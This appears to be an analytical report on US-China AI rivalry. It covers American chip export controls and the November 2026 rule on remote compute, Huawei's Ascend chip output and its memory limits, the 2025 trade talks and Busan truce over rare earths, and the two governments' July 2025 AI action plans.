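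Beijing replied on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of departing from what Trump and Xi had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", but asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

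The new rule angered China even though China was at that time blocking most H200s at its own border. The rule threatened an arrangement that suited Beijing well, because chips rented abroad let Chinese companies train better models without imported chips flooding the home market that Beijing wants to keep for Chinese chipmakers.

### What Chinese developers may lose

People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all foreign computing power, The Business Times reported on 26 November. One source thought the computing restrictions could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, already behind schedule, until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

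Less frequent releases would leave Moonshot further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. If every new model starts four months behind and the frontier advances steadily, a release every six months leaves Moonshot's newest model ten months behind just before its replacement arrives, and seven months behind on average. With one release a year, the average rises to ten months.

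Moonshot's estimate is for the worst case, though, and it comes from unnamed people. The rule leaves room for licences and smaller rentals, so the company may not lose everything. Chinese developers will also adapt. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with only 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times as large.

Data center operators in Asia have already been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 within weeks. This 7 percent drop is modest and may have other causes, but it is consistent with Chinese customers leaving. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expected a short-term squeeze that would give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development.

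### Bills in Congress and chips that report their location

A later administration could repeal the November rule as easily as this one repealed the diffusion rule. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would write control over remote access into law. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the Senate had not passed it by early December.

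Senators have also proposed giving Congress a say over chip sales to China and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, according to ABC News. The defence bill is a good place for such restrictions because Congress passes one every year.

The Chip Security Act would require chips to be tracked, and the usual proposal for doing this relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply that reaches a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds proves that the chip isn't in Shenzhen. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, since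 the network may be busy, and a smuggler can disconnect the chip. But if 2,000 chips stopped replying, the exporter could ask the buyer to explain.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could do something similar, which customers could choose to install. The bill would make location checks compulsory, which would help against smuggling but not against renting. A chip in Johor that Alibaba rents through another company would correctly report its location, so BIS would still depend on data center operators to find out who their customers are.

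## Huawei and the supply of Chinese-made AI chips

American controls on selling and renting out chips would matter much less if China could make enough good ones itself. Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, but that together they will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia produces that year. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, and the company cannot get enough fast memory to make many more.

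### What China has to make for itself

To replace Nvidia, China needs chip designs, factories, fast memory and usable software. Design is the easiest of these. Huawei has sold Ascend chips since 2018, and Alibaba, Baidu and the Beijing company Cambricon also design AI chips.

American rules stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, so Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it uses older machines that use light with a longer wavelength and print coarser lines. To get finer lines, it splits the pattern for one layer of a chip into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another. Every extra pass takes time on an expensive machine and adds a chance of misalignment. Even then, SMIC's best process in mass production fits only 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used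 for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

SMIC also has to throw away much of what it makes. A factory prints many copies of a circuit, called dies, on one silicon wafer, and a single defect can ruin a die. If defects land at random, the share of good dies (the yield) is about e^(−D × A), where A is the area of a die and D is the number of defects per unit area. In Epoch AI's example, a Huawei phone chip has an assumed yield of 70 percent, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that defect rate to Huawei's AI chips, which each contain two large dies.

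| Die | Area (square millimetres) | Yield | Cost of working silicon, per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 | 70% | 1 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% | 2 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% | 4 |

Each working die costs more when fewer of them work, because the cost of processing a wafer stays the same. SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate, so the percentages are only illustrative. The effect probably explains why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950, its newest chip.

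The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits production more than any other step. This memory is sold in stacks, and until recently Chinese companies bought nearly all of theirs from South Korea. China bought 13 million stacks before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline. Huawei's 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

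CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the main hope for a domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Huawei 910C chips, and that SMIC could by then produce enough dies for more than 5 million. Even if their SMIC forecast was several times too high, memory would still have been the limit. On 25 November 2026, Downing reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei had not named a source for the memory it was shipping as its own.

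Huawei's chips also have a software weakness that their specifications don't show. Software can greatly affect a chip's speed. Each chip in an Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second with one program for running AI models and 9,228 with another. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, though on paper it is almost 80 percent as fast.

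DeepSeek has since had more success with Ascend. It optimised V4, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that some of the training ran on them. But Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that Huawei did not specify which stage. Using Ascend chips for the final tuning would be a much smaller achievement than using them for the months of initial training on text.

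### Huawei's roadmap and what it delivered

On 18 September 2025 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced three generations of Ascend chips. In his speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu 2025), he promised a new generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. The table uses specifications from the speech and from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and converts speed into total processing performance, the score used in the American export rules.

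| Chip | Release date promised in 2025 | Status or date as of September 2026 | Total processing performance | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | In production | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | Early 2027 (DT version), mid-2027 (PR version) | 16,000 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | 32,000 | 14.4 |

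Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, scores 15,832, so the Ascend 960 will be Huawei's first chip to beat it. The 950 scores below the older 910C's roughly 12,500. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire took this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make advanced chips. That may be right, but the score exaggerates the decline. Unlike the 910C, the 950 has built-in support for the 8-bit numbers that many newer models use, so it should be somewhat faster on those models.

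The two versions of the 950 show how Huawei copes with scarce memory. They contain the same dies, but the 950PR has slower memory and is meant for reading users' prompts, which depends less on memory speed. The 950DT has faster memory and is meant for training and for writing answers. Xu described both kinds as high-bandwidth memory made to Huawei's own design. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to the cheaper memory found in phones, partly because a leaked picture shows the memory too far from the processor to be the high-bandwidth kind.

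Huawei has met or moved up its dates for individual chips, but its large systems have so far been smaller than promised. Xu said the Atlas 950 "SuperPoD", a machine with up to 8,192 chips, would go on sale in late 2026. The version Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展*. For the next generation, Xu had promised up to 15,488 chips. The system Huawei announced in September 2026 has 4,096, according to 杨 (2026) in *2026华为全联接大会*. Customers could not yet buy the larger versions, though Huawei may still build them.

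At the same event Huawei said it had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend systems. 董, in *华为全联接大会*, said they all used the new 950 chip, but TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) said they used the 910C. The 910C is much more plausible, because a thousand 950 systems of 1,024 chips each would have used about as many 950s as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make all year. The 950 systems had also only just entered commercial use, and Huawei planned to rent them out over the internet from 30 September in China and 30 November abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

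### Making up for slow chips with electricity

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of its 910C chips, compared with 72 Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares the two systems.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
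| Petaflops (16-bit numbers) | 300 | about 180 | 1.7 times |
| Petaflops per chip | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.3 times |
| Memory capacity | | | 3.6 times |
| Electricity | | | 4.1 times |
| Electricity per petaflop | | | 2.5 times |

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* put the last figure at 2.3, also citing SemiAnalysis. Either way, Huawei's system is faster overall but uses far more electricity for the same work.

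Using less energy-efficient hardware adds little to the total cost of AI computing, because electricity is a small part of it. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost about $6.4 billion, and its computers draw about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs about $120 million a year. Hardware that was 2.5 times as energy-efficient would save about $70 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of what the site cost to build.

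Getting enough power can be a bigger problem than paying for it, and China has an advantage here. Since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the whole American grid, according to Patel and colleagues. American companies often have to wait for new power plants or grid connections, but a shortage of electricity is much less likely to delay a Chinese company that has enough chips.

Electricity cannot make up for a shortage of memory, however. By these figures, the CloudMatrix uses about twice as much memory capacity per petaflop as Nvidia's system, and Huawei is short of memory. Bigger systems are also harder to use well. In the CloudMatrix, as in Nvidia's rack, all the chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. In Huawei's planned 8,192-chip machine, distant chips have to share connections, so its speed will depend on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between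 neighbouring chips.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 AI chip output differ by a factor of four. The actual disagreement is even larger, because the Commerce Department's figure covers all Chinese AI chips while the others cover only Huawei's.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 | |
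| McGuire's main scenario | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire's high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | about 300,000, without foreign memory |
| IDC, a market research firm | 812,000 | |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Foreign-made dies probably explain part of the difference between the estimates for 2025. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in breach of the controls, by ordering them through another Chinese company, Sophgo. A count of finished Ascend chips includes these dies, but a forecast of what SMIC could make would leave them out. The estimates also differ because some count dies and others count finished chips, and each 910C needs two dies. The figure of about 800,000 is the most convincing, because IDC's count of shipments agrees with estimates based on parts. The Commerce Department's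 figure was far below what Chinese customers would receive, though it may have been closer to what China could make alone.

The two estimates for 2026 that are furthest apart, 300,000 and 1.5 million chips, allow for about the same number with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million consists of 750,000 of the 950PR, which needs no high-bandwidth memory, 430,000 of the 910C with stockpiled or smuggled memory, 80,000 of the 950DT with smuggled memory, and only 240,000 of the 950DT with Chinese memory. Patel and colleagues had expected Chinese memory to be enough for roughly the same number. If Downing is right that nobody in China makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, even 240,000 may be too high.

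IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, of which 55 percent were Nvidia's and 41 percent Chinese. These shares overstate Chinese companies' position because cards differ in computing power. Epoch AI converts chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing their speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 equal about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million equal about 23 million.

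### Each country's share of computing power and spending

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a figure that includes Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's share at about an eighth, slightly higher because it includes the foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent. That share is equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, but the true figure could plausibly be from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

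American computing power is also more concentrated, which helps with large training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google alone owns roughly a quarter of the world's total, about twice what all Chinese companies can use. The Horinger data center has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

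The gap in spending is similar. In December 2025 McGuire wrote that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that the ratio would reach nine to one by 2027. Alibaba, for example, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion in 2025 alone, though that figure included warehouses.

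McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they cannot get chips. The shortage is certainly part of the reason, but they also have less to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Chinese chips also give them less computing power for their money. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Nvidia's B300 performs about 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, though the two are level on memory speed per dollar.

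### Do the controls backfire?

Critics say the export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, and there is evidence of a real effort to expand it. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, lists new memory chips, processors and Huawei's faster roadmap as advances made while American restrictions tightened.

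The controls also pushed Huawei to plan chips with layers of logic stacked on top of one another, a technique it calls LogicFolding, because SMIC cannot pack many more transistors into a single layer. Huawei is starting with phone chips and expects to use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030. The United States does not control most of the bonding equipment this requires. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of this equipment, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

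But the critics' argument is much stronger against a ban on finished Nvidia chips, which does give Huawei customers, than against controls on memory and chipmaking machines, which deprive Huawei of what it needs to supply them. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the memory controls in the 2025 trade talks, which it is unlikely to have done if the controls were helping China. Xu himself told customers that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time".

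McGuire argues the opposite, that the controls constrain China more as demand grows. So far the figures support this. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's chip count nearly doubles in 2026, but many of the new chips are slower than the 910C, so by a rough calculation its total computing power grows by only about half.

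Epoch AI also estimated Huawei's output if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026, Nvidia would have about 73 times as much usable memory and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, CXMT's expansion would reduce Nvidia's memory advantage to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, so its output would still be about 100 times Huawei's. Huawei would then be making the equivalent of about a million H100s a year. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese companies supplied, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

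The pressure could ease after that. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be about one-seventh of Nvidia's projected output in 2028, but it would give China far more computing power of its own than it has now to train and run models.

Forecasters have also underestimated Huawei before. The Commerce Department did so in 2025, and Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it found more foreign memory. They had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei used the slower memory in half of its 2026 chips, for the part of the work where memory speed matters least.

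On present evidence, US export controls have made China try harder to build its own chips but have also left it with far fewer chips than it would otherwise have. The controls are most likely to backfire in software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. When developers can't get Western chips, they have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and they find and report the faults in Huawei's CANN software that make Ascend chips hard to use. Huawei can fix those faults without foreign memory or chipmaking machines, and the improvements would remain if Washington later lifted the controls.

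## The official talks of 2025: trade, rare earths and the Busan truce

In 2025 China responded to American chip controls by requiring export licences for minerals that foreign chipmakers need. The two governments held five rounds of trade talks that year, and Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. They held no official dialogue on AI, which came up mainly through the chips, software and minerals it depends on. In September 2026, an Al Jazeera report, *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), still called AI "a relatively new issue" in negotiations long dominated by trade.

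The new administration did not resume the Geneva AI talks of May 2024. Sullivan had already found it uninterested in them. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said at an international summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer then took charge of relations with Beijing, negotiating with Vice Premier He Lifeng. None of the three was responsible for AI policy, and by April they were dealing with tariffs of more than 100 percent.

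### The first trade of minerals for chip software

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Many countries have deposits, but separating the metals is difficult and polluting, and China does about 90 percent of the world's refining. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of them: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement also covered magnets made with these seven metals and applied to exports to every country.

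A licence requirement lets officials control how quickly goods leave without banning their export. The law firm CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* describes longer approval times and delays at several European manufacturers. In May only 46 tons of rare-earth magnets reached the United States from China.

Negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May and agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days. On 13 May, the day after they published their joint statement, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips in any country risked breaking American export rules, because the chips were probably made with American technology. Beijing said the warning undermined the Geneva deal, while Washington complained that China was still holding back rare earths. In late May the United States began to require licences for sales to China of software for designing advanced chips.

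The London round, on 9 and 10 June, settled that dispute. China agreed to speed up its mineral licences in exchange for the United States lifting the software restrictions, which it did in early July. Magnet shipments to the United States rose to 353 tons in June (Leonard, Wingrove and Dlouhy, *Trump extends China truce for 90 days, averting tariff hike*). The London deal made American export controls negotiable four months before Busan. Lutnick also linked the July reversal on Nvidia's H20 to rare earths.

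The Stockholm round in late July led only to a longer tariff pause. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the White House told the Commerce Department during these months to hold off on new technology restrictions. The talks in Madrid on 14 and 15 September were mainly about the sale of TikTok's American business, including a licence for the algorithm that chooses users' videos. Bessent reportedly said there that Washington would keep its existing technology restrictions but add no new ones.

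### The American rule on subsidiaries

On 29 September BIS greatly expanded its export restrictions by announcing the Affiliates Rule, which applied the Entity List's restrictions to companies owned by listed firms. Until then BIS had treated a subsidiary as a separate company, free to buy controlled goods unless it was listed by name. A listed firm could therefore avoid the restrictions by setting up new companies faster than BIS could list them.

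The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the new rule automatically restricted any company in which one or more listed firms owned at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. Stakes held by different listed firms were added together, so if Huawei held 30 percent of a company and another listed firm held 25 percent, the rule covered it. Restrictions also passed down a chain of ownership. If Huawei owned 60 percent of company A, and A owned half of company B, the rule covered both, even though Huawei's share of B's profits would be only 30 percent.

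Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China's Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025) names Huawei among the firms that BIS wanted to stop from using affiliates. But the rule would not have stopped every workaround, since Huawei obtained its TSMC dies through Sophgo, which was not a Huawei subsidiary.

China's Commerce Ministry condemned the rule about an hour after the announcement. Hu Xijin, a well-known nationalist commentator, wrote that many saw the rule as an attempt to gain leverage for the next talks. Geopolitechs also considered the possibility that the Commerce Department and the Treasury were pursuing conflicting aims, as they may have been in May. Either way, Chinese officials had reason to think that a promise from Bessent did not bind the rest of his government.

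### China's controls of 9 October

On 9 October China published new controls on rare earths, batteries and industrial diamonds. The most ambitious, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, required foreign companies to get Chinese permission before shipping certain goods from one foreign country to another. It covered magnets, parts containing them, and the metal targets used to deposit thin films, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value or if a foreign factory had made the item with Chinese rare-earth technology.

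China had copied the idea from the United States, whose controls also cover foreign products that contain American content or use American technology. But the American content threshold is usually 25 percent, 250 times China's 0.1 percent. The notice also had its own 50 percent rule for subsidiaries of companies on Chinese control lists.

The ministry sorted applications by who would use the goods and for what:

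| Use or user | How the ministry would decide |
|---|---|
| Foreign armed forces, listed companies and their subsidiaries, weapons of mass destruction, anything that could improve military capabilities | Refusal in principle |
| Research on or production of logic chips of 14 nanometres or less, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the equipment and materials to make them | Case by case |
| Research on AI with potential military uses | Case by case |
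| Emergency medicine and disaster relief | No licence needed, but exporters had to notify the ministry |

The 14-nanometre limit resembles the one in the American rules of October 2022, and every leading AI chip falls below it. The 256-layer limit applies to flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, not to the high-bandwidth memory beside AI chips. "AI with potential military uses" has no obvious limit, because a general-purpose model that can write code or analyse images could also help an army. On paper these categories were milder than the American default of refusing licences, but they gave Chinese officials a say over almost any advanced chip factory in the world.

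China also barred its companies from dealing with TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them. In 2024 the firm found a TSMC part in one of Huawei's Ascend chips, which led to an American investigation.

### How a mineral licence can delay a machine

Dysprosium helps magnets stay magnetic when they get hot, so manufacturers add it to magnets for lithography machines and for ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon. For example, a Japanese company could make a magnet with Chinese dysprosium, a German company could build the magnet into a motor, and ASML in the Netherlands could put the motor into a machine for TSMC.

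Under the April rules, only the export of the dysprosium from China needed a licence. Under the October rules, the Japanese company would also have needed one to send the magnet to Germany, and the German company another to send the motor to the Netherlands. Each company would have had to tell its customer how much of the product's value came from Chinese rare earths. Because the finished machine makes chips below 14 nanometres, officials would have examined the applications case by case. Chinese regulations give them 45 working days to decide. If the three companies applied one after another, ASML could have waited 135 working days, or 27 weeks, for its motor.

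The 0.1 percent threshold would have affected parts much more than finished machines. A $5,000 motor would reach it with $5 worth of Chinese dysprosium, but a $200 million lithography machine would need $200,000 worth, which is probably far more than it contains. Geopolitechs cites a person familiar with ASML as saying the company was nonetheless preparing for disruption and lobbying Dutch and American officials.

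Chip factories also need rare earths to keep their existing machines running. Etching machines carve circuits with a corrosive fluorine plasma, so manufacturers line the chambers with compounds of the rare earth yttrium to protect them. These linings wear out, and a factory that runs out of replacements has to take machines out of use.

The effect on a data center would be slower and less direct. AI chips contain very little of these metals, so the operator would mostly see new chips arrive late. Hard disks and cooling fans contain rare-earth magnets, some with dysprosium, but a shortage of those would be easier to work around. Existing stocks would soften all of these effects for a while.

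### What Trump and Xi agreed in Busan

Trump responded to the October package by threatening an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and controls on "critical software". Negotiators worked out a truce in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and the two presidents confirmed it in Busan four days later. The research company Kharon quoted Bessent describing the central exchange, in which the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year "in return for" the suspension of China's rare-earth licensing regime.

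The governments released no joint text, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* noted. Their accounts of the April licences differed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which would mean "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". But China kept the licence requirement. In December it began to issue general licences, which spare an exporter from applying for each shipment, according to Trivium China's *Rare earth general licenses, soybean purchases show durability of US-China trade truce*. In September 2026 a senior American official still complained that China's supply of critical minerals had "not been up to par".

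The table shows what the truce covered and how long each pause now lasts.

| Measure | Paused from | Paused until |
|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | 10 November 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese rare-earth controls of October 2025 | 7 November 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | November 2025 | 27 January 2027 |
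| Chinese rare-earth licensing of April 2025 | Not paused, but eased by general licences | |
| American chip controls of 2022 to 2024 | Not paused | |

Only the Chinese side mentioned AI in its official account. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi named AI as an area with "good potential" for joint work, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. He asked the responsible departments to strengthen their dialogue. The offer was vague and did not refer to the dangers of advanced AI, but Xi made it in public and at the highest level. The White House fact sheet covers chips only in promises that China would end its investigations of American semiconductor companies and let the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simpler chips, resume exports.

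Before the meeting, Trump had praised Nvidia's Blackwell chip and suggested he might discuss it with Xi, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2025) records him telling reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about chips in general and that China would speak to Nvidia about buying some, but "we're not talking about the Blackwell". He said he had told Xi that the matter was between China and Nvidia, with the United States as a kind of "referee", although Nvidia could not sell its advanced chips to China without an American licence. Greer added that the talks had focused on rare earths.

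Huang told reporters the next day that he hoped to sell Blackwell chips in China "someday" (Fortune, 2025). That December, Trump approved sales of the older H200 there instead.

### Stability or a sale of security

At Busan each government mostly suspended measures it had only recently introduced. The Affiliates Rule was six weeks old when the pause began, and the parts of Notice 61 that covered foreign-made goods were not due to take effect until 1 December. The older controls that caused most of the damage stayed in place. In terms of the measures alone, the two countries were roughly back where they had been in mid-September.

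The security objection is mainly about precedent. In 2024 Washington had refused to ease chip controls in exchange for Chinese promises on AI safety, and American officials had long said that those controls were matters of national security and not negotiable. In 2025 they traded restrictions on chip software in London and the Affiliates Rule in Busan. If the rule was needed to keep American technology from Huawei, the pause gives Huawei's unlisted subsidiaries 14 months to buy controlled goods that the rule would have denied them. If it was not needed, Beijing has good reason to treat the next American security rule as something to bargain over too. China has also learned that threatening mineral supplies can win concessions on technology.

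Defenders of the deal can answer that it also protected US security, because American weapons and chipmaking equipment need rare earths that the United States cannot quickly get elsewhere. The United States kept Blackwell chips out of the deal and kept its controls on memory and chipmaking machines, which constrain Huawei far more than the Affiliates Rule would have. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Andrew Harding (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, made a similar case for Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He concluded that the United States had won economic gains there "without compromising national security", though the truce remained fragile. But the Beijing summit only maintained the truce, so his conclusion doesn't settle whether the original deal was wise.

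The Busan truce has lasted better than the cool early reactions suggested. DW's *Trump-Xi talks buy time not trust over trade dispute* (2025) called the meeting "more show than substance". Gupta's *Xi-Trump September Summit* (2026) found relations "well-anchored in the short-term" even though both governments had kept adding smaller restrictions. The United States had blocked imports or sales of Chinese drones, routers and power inverters, and in August China tightened controls on drone exports and opened a review of products from Palo Alto Networks, an American security company. Gupta regards the American measures as "pinpricks" that officials deliberately kept too small to endanger the truce.

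The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing was a significant measure. China's Commerce Ministry complained that it departed from what the two presidents had agreed, which is hard to judge without a joint text. The White House's account of Busan contains no promise to stop adding chip controls, though Bessent had reportedly given one in Madrid. Beijing evidently still thought the truce was worth keeping. Wang (2026) reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* that on 24 November, a week after protesting, the ministry extended its pause on the gallium and germanium ban by two months.

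So far, the case that the Busan truce stabilised relations is stronger than the case that the US gave up much security in it. The precedent could still prove harmful, depending on which country first reduces its dependence on the other. On the same trip to Asia, Trump signed minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand, and China has been building up its chip industry for years. Refining rare earths outside China is expensive and slow, but the technology is old and well understood. Replacing ASML's best machines is much harder, which suggests that China's leverage may fade sooner than America's.

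On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's visit to the White House, Bessent announced an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. Gupta had expected another full year. Bessent said the two sides wanted to see whether they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Without a deal or another extension, the Affiliates Rule automatically takes effect again, and China's October controls can return at the same time, including the parts that have never taken effect.

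## The American and Chinese AI action plans of July 2025

The United States and China both published AI plans in late July 2025, as their negotiators prepared for trade talks in Stockholm. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 23 July and set a goal of "global dominance". The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, followed on 26 July and described AI as an "international public good". China released its plan at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai whose date had been set long before, so officials probably did not write it as a reply to the American plan.

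The two documents have different purposes. The American plan is a list of tasks for federal agencies, usually with one agency in charge of each. The Chinese plan consists of 13 appeals to the world and assigns no tasks to Chinese ministries. It shows how Beijing wants other countries to see it, while China's domestic policy is in other documents. A line-by-line comparison therefore makes the two governments look more different than they are.

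### What the plans contain

| Subject | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Win a "race" by innovating faster than competitors and building data centers and power supplies quickly | Build digital infrastructure faster around the world, especially in developing countries |
| Regulation | Remove rules that slow AI down, and keep federal AI money from states with burdensome ones | Sort AI systems into tiers by risk, and coordinate rules between countries |
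| Open-weight models | Encourage them for their "geostrategic value", but let developers decide | Build open-source communities across borders and share technical documents |
| Exports | Sell complete AI systems to allies and deny chips to adversaries | Remove "technology barriers" and help poorer countries use AI |
| Risk | Test frontier models for help with hacking and weapons, and study how models work | Assess risks, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses |
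| International bodies | Use American influence against heavy regulation and Chinese influence | Make the United Nations the "main channel" |
| The other country | Names China as a source of censorship and unwelcome influence | Names no country |

The American plan is more specific than China's about extreme risks, despite its opposition to regulation. It directs CAISI, the government's model-testing center, to check whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also states that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. China's plan calls for "controllability" and measures against misuse but doesn't mention weapons.
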